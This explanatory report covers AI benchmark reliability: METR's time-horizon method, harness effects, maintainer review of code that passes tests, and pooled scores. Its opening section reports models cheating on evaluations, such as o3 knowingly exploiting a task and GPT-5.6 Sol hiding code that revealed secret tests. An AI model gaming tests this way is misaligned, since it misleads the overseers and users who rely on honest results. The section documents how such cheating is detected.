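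Ignorance of the rules explains little of this cheating. After o3 planned the graphics chip trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though a few used simpler tricks, such as starting their clock late.

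To find cheating, METR inspected suspiciously high scores and had another language model read the records of each run. People then reviewed what these methods flagged. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, both methods caught the same two instances of cheating, but the check of high scores missed two others and the language model missed one. METR removes the successful cheating it finds before publishing results, so its figures include only the cheating it missed. A benchmark scored entirely by a program would count all successful cheating as success.

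By 2026, the treatment of cheating could determine the result of a whole evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

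| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success inflates the score, but counting it as failure may understate Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

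Dealing with cheating takes much of the effort of running such a test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, some staff look for others by hand, and several people then review each flagged run and decide its score. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs should take only about a day. This work makes automatic marking less quick and cheap than it is supposed to be.

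### Better scores through a better harness

The dispute over Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games concerned differences in test setup, not cheating. The widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Astra ran in the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves, while Sol ran in the Standard harness. OpenAI listed the two figures side by side in the results table of its launch announcement and noted in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness.

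OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings. It trained its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, let them do so. Other developers can switch on the same features, which aren't specific to the puzzle games. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models under the settings that customers use. ARC Prize, however, thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

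The settings made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning effort level, including "none". In the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The Standard score depends heavily on how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning, a handicap that neither human players nor most of OpenAI's customers have. The higher score seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do in normal use.

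The comparison with Sol is harder to defend. TNW gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they helped as much on the private games, Sol would have scored a little over 20%, still far behind Astra. Rival models can also benefit from the software around them. Claude Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, although it scored 30.2% in OpenAI's table. A customer who compared only the scores in that table could easily credit Astra with an advantage that came from its software setup.

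Reporting the best of several runs can raise a score further. OpenAI's launch scores are the highest each model achieved at any effort level. This hardly matters for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, because its average across the six effort levels in the Provider Adapter was about 98%. It matters more on a small or noisy test, where one of six runs may score high by luck.

Some of the launch figures also changed after publication. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered metrics, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that models, harnesses and grading methods are often still changing in the last hours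 before a launch. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Automatic tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. They check only whether a program behaves correctly in the situations somebody thought to test. The people who maintain a software project also want new code to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project before they accept it, and they may notice errors the tests miss.

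METR's *Research Update* (2025) assessed AI-written code on whether it passed the developers' tests and whether it was ready to merge into the project. The 18 real tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff closely reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge.

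Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which the projects expect contributors to supply. Three had inadequate documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and two had other quality problems, such as long-winded or fragile code. One didn't do its main job correctly. Apart from errors in the main job, these faults were about as common in the solutions that passed as in those that failed, so the test results were little help in predicting which solutions had them.

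The study was small, and METR's staff, rather than the maintainers, judged the code. Both projects are also large and have stricter standards than much commercial software. METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study published in March. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each solution.

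The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR treated this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points, and LeadDev reports a rejection rate between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

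For each rejection, reviewers recorded whether the main reason was that the solution didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Some rejections were about style, but The Decoder points out that many were for basic errors in what the code did. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to get a solution accepted, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

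METR also had maintainers review a small number of solutions that had failed the automatic tests. They found a valid solution among the failures for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found many tests that rejected correct work in its audit, but it deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. METR's sample wasn't chosen that way. The same benchmark can reject good solutions to some problems and accept bad solutions to others, and these errors don't cancel out for someone who wants to know whether a particular piece of code is usable.

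Code can be useful without being ready to merge. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that the solutions that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. The estimate is rough and rests on only four solutions, but if it is right, the agent had done most of the job. Forgotten documentation is easy to add, and the agent could probably write it if asked. But somebody still has to read the code to find out which repairs it needs, so an employer can't simply leave the agent to finish the work.

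The larger study also suggests that much of the rejected code was not nearly finished. Maintainers estimated, as a percentage, how close each solution was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted everything above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half of their scores on the automatic tests. About 85% of the human solutions met this lower standard.

The comparison with people is also unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments from a reviewer and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults. However, it asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

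The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have come out since. We can't tell from these data whether the gap between automatic test scores and acceptance by maintainers was already closing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

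Companies have started giving models the kind of instructions METR had in mind. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary complexity and aim for code that was ready to merge. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, almost the same as Claude Fable 5's 64.9%. OpenAI didn't publish a score for Astra without the instructions, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

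## How the 50% time horizon is calculated and what it says about reliability

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which mean little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is instead the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

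A model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours is expected to succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that would take a programmer 27 hours, or more than three working days. This doesn't show that the model can reliably take over three days of a programmer's work. At a success rate of 80% or 99%, the time horizon would be much shorter. How much shorter depends partly on the curve METR uses to calculate it.

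### From human timings to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

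The researchers measured these times by having skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks. They used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow person affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.

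Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula is:

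P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. METR finds the values of h and b that best match the model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

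The 50% horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so a model's results on tasks that take minutes can change it even if the horizon is many hours long.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours.

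This ratio also determines the slope, b. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Getting from 27 hours to 5.4 takes 2.32 halvings of the task length, so b is ln 4 divided by 2.32, or about 0.6. Each halving then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes about 7.7 halvings, which reduces the task length from 27 hours to about 8 minutes.

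Newer models seem to have a larger ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of just over one hour. If the ratio were ten, the model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 47 seconds.

The gap between a strong model's 50% and 80% horizons is partly due to occasional failures on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the best fit becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled,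 to over 2 hours.

When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same data, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. The standard curve may therefore overstate how well models do on very long tasks and understate how reliable they are on moderately long ones.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

The 8-minute and 47-second figures are extrapolations, and METR has too few tasks to check them. One of the original paper's main authors writes in a METR note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has about a one in five chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 30 tasks would be weak evidence that it had reached 99%. The tasks need to be diverse because 300 similar ones might not include the kind that the model fails in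 actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that far more than 2% of the tasks were faulty. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them reliably.

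METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. This is weak evidence about how fast the 99% horizon grows, because each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. Even if the growth rates were identical, METR wouldn't know how long the 99% horizon is today.

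### How much depends on the assumed curve

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve for METR's data. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute that the task would take a human. The agent's success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes is then P = 2^(−t/h), where h is again the 50% horizon in minutes, so the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h.

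If a task were a long chain of steps, each with the same chance of ruining the whole attempt, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 2.5% chance of failing for each hour of human work. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of 23 minutes. But on very long tasks, it would do worse than the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts, succeeding 6% of the time at 108 hours instead of 23%.

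*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies both curves to mathematical programming puzzles and points out that the logistic curve is more flexible but needs an extra parameter for each model. Ord's curve has no adjustable slope, so its 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's figures, the 80% horizon is between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon.

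In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute, and Ord now thinks it probably falls as a task goes on. Ord now uses a Weibull curve, which can be written as P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the task length and h is the 50% time horizon. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites estimates of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

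The table applies each curve to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The two logistic columns use an assumed 80% horizon that is one-fifth or one-tenth as long.

| Success rate | Logistic, ratio of 5 | Logistic, ratio of 10 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 42 minutes | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
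| 99% | 8 minutes | 47 seconds | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

The estimates differ by a factor of about three at 80% and about thirty at 99%. The data do little to narrow this range. When METR tested various curves on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve predicted the results about equally well.

Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 blog post, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. It estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the logistic curve already reflects this variation because METR fits it to both easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long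 as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had mistaken errors in METR's estimates of human times for real differences in difficulty. The post's author agreed that it had misdescribed METR's method, but maintained that the low estimate holds if the human times are correct.

Zhao shows that we also can't infer from these curves how the risk of failure changes during a task. The average hazard rate can fall even if an agent doesn't get safer once it is past the opening steps. For example, if half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 1%, most of the attempts still going after 20 hours will be on the safer tasks. The average hazard rate will have fallen, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling,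 constant or rising.

A model can also do worse on the start of a long task than on the same work given as a short task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they began a chain of 48. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Because the experiment used an artificial task and a small model, we can't tell from it how large the effect would be for a leading agent working on real software.

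### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others. In the first case, a model that makes four independent attempts at each task will solve about 94% of the tasks at least once and about 6% all four times. In the second, both figures are 50%.

Real models are somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

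The same pattern appears across METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) measured how often all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. This should happen about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent and the standard curve gave the right success rates, but it happened 83% of the time.

Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly shortens its time horizon less than the logistic curve alone would suggest. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. On average, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. At that ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an even chance of four successes on tasks of between 11 and 12 hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, four successes in a row would require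 an 84% success rate per attempt, which the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 would put at just under 4 hours.

Because of this consistency, a company that gives a model the same kinds of task every week can test it several times on each kind, keep using it where it always succeeds, and leave the rest to people. Someone with a single new task benefits less, because a model that has failed once will often fail again. Four successes out of four don't show that a model is 99% reliable, since a model with an 84% success rate would get the same result about half the time.

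### When a 50% success rate is enough

A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed task from scratch, they spend an average of c + (1 − p)t hours per task. Using the model saves time whenever c is less than pt.

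If a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, using it saves time only if checking the result takes less than four hours. A programmer who can check the result in half an hour, and does the task themselves if the model failed, spends 4.5 hours on average instead of eight. If reading and understanding the code takes five hours, the average rises to nine hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model.

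This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. Maintainers' reviews of code that had passed automatic tests showed that a quick check can miss a lot. A missed failure may also be far worse than having to redo the task, for example if it deletes a company's customer records. The METR note says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because reliability is critical or the results are hard to verify.

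For the same reason, doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can automate. According to the note, even if a model needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out.

### How the figures have grown

When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, the longest was about an hour. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They were more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

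METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise, but they remained rough. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon went from 4 hours 49 minutes (interval about 2 to 21 hours) to 5 hours 20 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

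The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspected the drop simply showed how much a few tasks can change the estimate. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

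Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

METR built harder tasks for its November 2026 update, which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons at 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 works out to one doubling every 4.2 months. That rough calculation compares different sets of tasks, but it also points to much faster progress than the original rate.

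### What two reanalyses found

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead and found it close to METR's assumption, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for models.

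A small improvement can therefore carry a model across this stretch. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. It changed the estimates most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original confidence intervals.

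They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks longer than those METR has used could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. A jump from 27 hours to 100 might then represent a much smaller or larger improvement than it appears to.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human timings behind METR's task lengths. METR treats each length as exact, although it often comes from a few people's attempts or from an estimate. It also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when someone gives up after five hours, that suggests the task takes longer than five hours, so leaving out failures can make tasks look too short. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

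If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all task lengths equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

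Both reanalyses support METR's finding that horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially. They give much less support for treating a particular horizon as precise, or for ranking one model above another because its horizon is 20% longer.

### What METR says a horizon does not mean

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long a model can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen a model's horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because several people could divide up the problems. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another.

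The people METR timed were also new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The models performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, an experienced maintainer would need 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

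METR also says that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can be far shorter. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and less definite goals.

None of the tasks in METR's original suite involved working back and forth with a person. According to the METR note, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI does as well on a three-year project as an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. The note concludes that there is no right interpretation, because results on these tasks can't show which is true.

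## How a pooled score hides slow domains

A pooled score combines results on tasks from several domains into one figure. It mainly reflects performance in whichever domain supplies most of the tasks, which is often coding in tests of AI agents.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 coding tasks and 20 tasks from other office work. A model that completes 60% of the coding tasks and 10% of the others scores 50%. A second model that completes 50% of each kind also scores 50%, but it would succeed five times as often as the first in an office that writes no code.

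Pooling distorts change over time even more. In the next example, also invented, a model improves a lot at coding and hardly at all at anything else. The last row shows how it would do in a job where coding makes up a tenth of the tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 40% | 90% |
| Other tasks | 20% | 22% |
| Benchmark, 80% coding | 36% | 76% |
| Job, 10% coding | 22% | 29% |

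The benchmark score more than doubles, while the success rate across the whole job rises by about seven percentage points. Coding is a small part of the job but accounts for five of those points. On the rest of the job, the model completes one more task in every 50 than it did before.

### The gap as a formula

It is easier to write the general rule in terms of loss, which here means the share of tasks the model fails:

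Loss in the job − loss on the benchmark = Σᵢ (jᵢ − bᵢ) × ℓᵢ

For each type of task i, jᵢ is its share of the job, bᵢ is its share of the benchmark, and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on it. Σ means we add up the results for all the types. If some failures do more harm than others, ℓᵢ can be the average harm from the model's errors instead.

After the improvement in the example, the model fails 10% of coding tasks and 78% of the others. Coding contributes (0.1 − 0.8) × 10, or −7 points, and other work contributes (0.9 − 0.2) × 78, or about 55 points. The model's failure rate is therefore about 48 percentage points higher in the job than on the benchmark. The gap was 14 points before the improvement, so it more than tripled even though the model got better at both kinds of work.

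The shares in the job and the shares in the benchmark each add up to one, so their differences add up to zero. If a model were equally good at everything, there would therefore be no gap, whatever the weights. A model can also do better on the job than on the benchmark. For example, a team that only writes code would see a 10% failure rate from a model that fails 24% of the benchmark.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model of this kind of mismatch. "Jagged" means that a system performs unevenly across tasks. An organisation often chooses a system by its benchmark score, which reflects one mix of tasks, and then uses it on a different mix. Gans finds that the system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst, so the job's extra weight in the formula falls on tasks with high losses.

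A company that knows its own mix of tasks can predict the gap between a model's benchmark score and its performance on the job. It can audit its work before committing to a system, check the output where failures are likely, and pay for improvements where they will help most. In the example, raising the model's success on non-coding tasks by ten points would add nine points in the job but only two on the benchmark. Raising its success on coding by ten points would add one point in the job and eight on the benchmark. A developer who wanted a better published score would therefore work on coding, which would help the office very little.

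Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The office could calculate its own weighted score of 29% from the separate scores of 90% and 22%, but not from the pooled 76%.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) also gives a reason to expect the gap to disadvantage users in general. It compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the planks between them sag more when the span is longer. Suppose the spans alternate between two metres and eight metres. A benchmark that tested each span once would reflect the average span of five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. If the pylons are placed at random, the average span a walker experiences is twice the plain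 average, and so is the expected error in Gans's model.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres, but 80% of the walker's distance is still on the four-metre spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve. A user who could see the pylons would do much better by using the model on the short spans and doing the rest of the work themselves.

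The doubling assumes that people's tasks fall evenly along the whole bridge. AI companies have good reason to build pylons where paying customers' tasks fall, which would make the gap smaller. Gans also says that the exact factor may not hold for more realistic task spaces with many dimensions. The argument still shows why an average that weights every subject equally may not match anyone's experience, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark.

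Reweighting corrects only the mix of tasks. It still uses the model's benchmark loss on each type of task, which may be too low. If maintainers would reject half the code that passes a test, the 90% score for coding is too high even before anyone weights it.

### Behind is different from slow

One set of scores can't distinguish a domain where models are bad now from one where they are improving slowly. If a model's 50% time horizon in a domain is 10 minutes, it has to grow 48-fold, or about 5.6 doublings, to reach eight hours. That would take about 22 months if the horizon doubled every four months, but 89 months, or almost seven and a half years, if it doubled every 16 months.

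Now suppose the coding horizon has already reached eight hours and doubles every four months. If the other domain's horizon doubles just as fast, it will always be 22 months behind. If it doubles every 16 months, it falls further behind. After 16 months, the coding horizon is 128 hours and the other is 20 minutes, so the gap has grown from 48-fold to 384-fold.

Percentage scores make the two cases hard to tell apart. On a logistic curve with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 10-minute horizon completes about 3% of eight-hour tasks. When its horizon doubles, it completes about 6%. The three-point rise looks like stagnation, though the horizon has grown by the same proportion as a coding horizon that goes from eight hours to 16.

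### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tried to measure both the level of AI capability and its rate of improvement outside METR's own software tasks. It relied almost entirely on published scores from nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people and used those estimates to convert the scores into time horizons.

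The human times varied widely in quality. For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged two experts' recorded times for each question. For MATH, a set of contest problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried 28 of them and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, Kwa assumed medians of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memories of practising for job interviews. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, METR took the lengths of human demonstrations and increased them to account for the 28% of tasks that people failed.

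Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's suite, the resulting horizons were within a factor of two of those from the full method. The error can be larger when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

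For science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, measured on OSWorld and on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast, so METR put computer use roughly two years behind. This is similar to the invented domain that stays 22 months behind coding.

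Growth was slowest in driving. METR counted an hour of driving as a successful hour-long task if the self-driving system didn't hand over control and the driver didn't take over. By that measure, the horizon for Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for a set of mathematics contest questions. The driving data came from tracking apps and reports by owners, who may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't get the data to include it.

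Some domains had no meaningful horizon. For example, the length of a video barely affected how hard it was to answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a very poor measure of its ability to do long pieces of work.

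A pooled score can also hide differences in the level of ability between domains, as happened with chess. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports Tamay Besiroglu's observation that measuring time horizons in chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but chess programs clearly became very strong while computers remained useless at most office work. An average over chess and office work would not have shown that difference.

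METR found no domain where growth was slower than exponential. This may not hold for work in general, because researchers may build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US, were almost absent from the benchmarks. Computer use was the only domain with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind usually catch up.

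### How computer use caught up

Computer use did close much of the gap with human performance. In spring 2025, the best system on OSWorld scored 42.5%, according to Ho, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives a score of 66.3%, which is close to the human one. Ho had expected models to pass 85% by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic if 66.3% was the best result by then.

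Scores on the newer OSWorld 2.0 don't continue the series from the original test. Astra's 72.6% comes from an offline version, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. On that version, OpenAI reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is close to the human score on the original test only by coincidence. The new scoring also gives partial credit, so Astra didn't necessarily complete 72.6% of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how long the tasks take people with these scores, so we can't calculate a time horizon to compare with METR's.

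There are other signs of progress. The original OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Models often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, Astra scores 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra also took about 47% less time per OSWorld 2.0 task than Sol.

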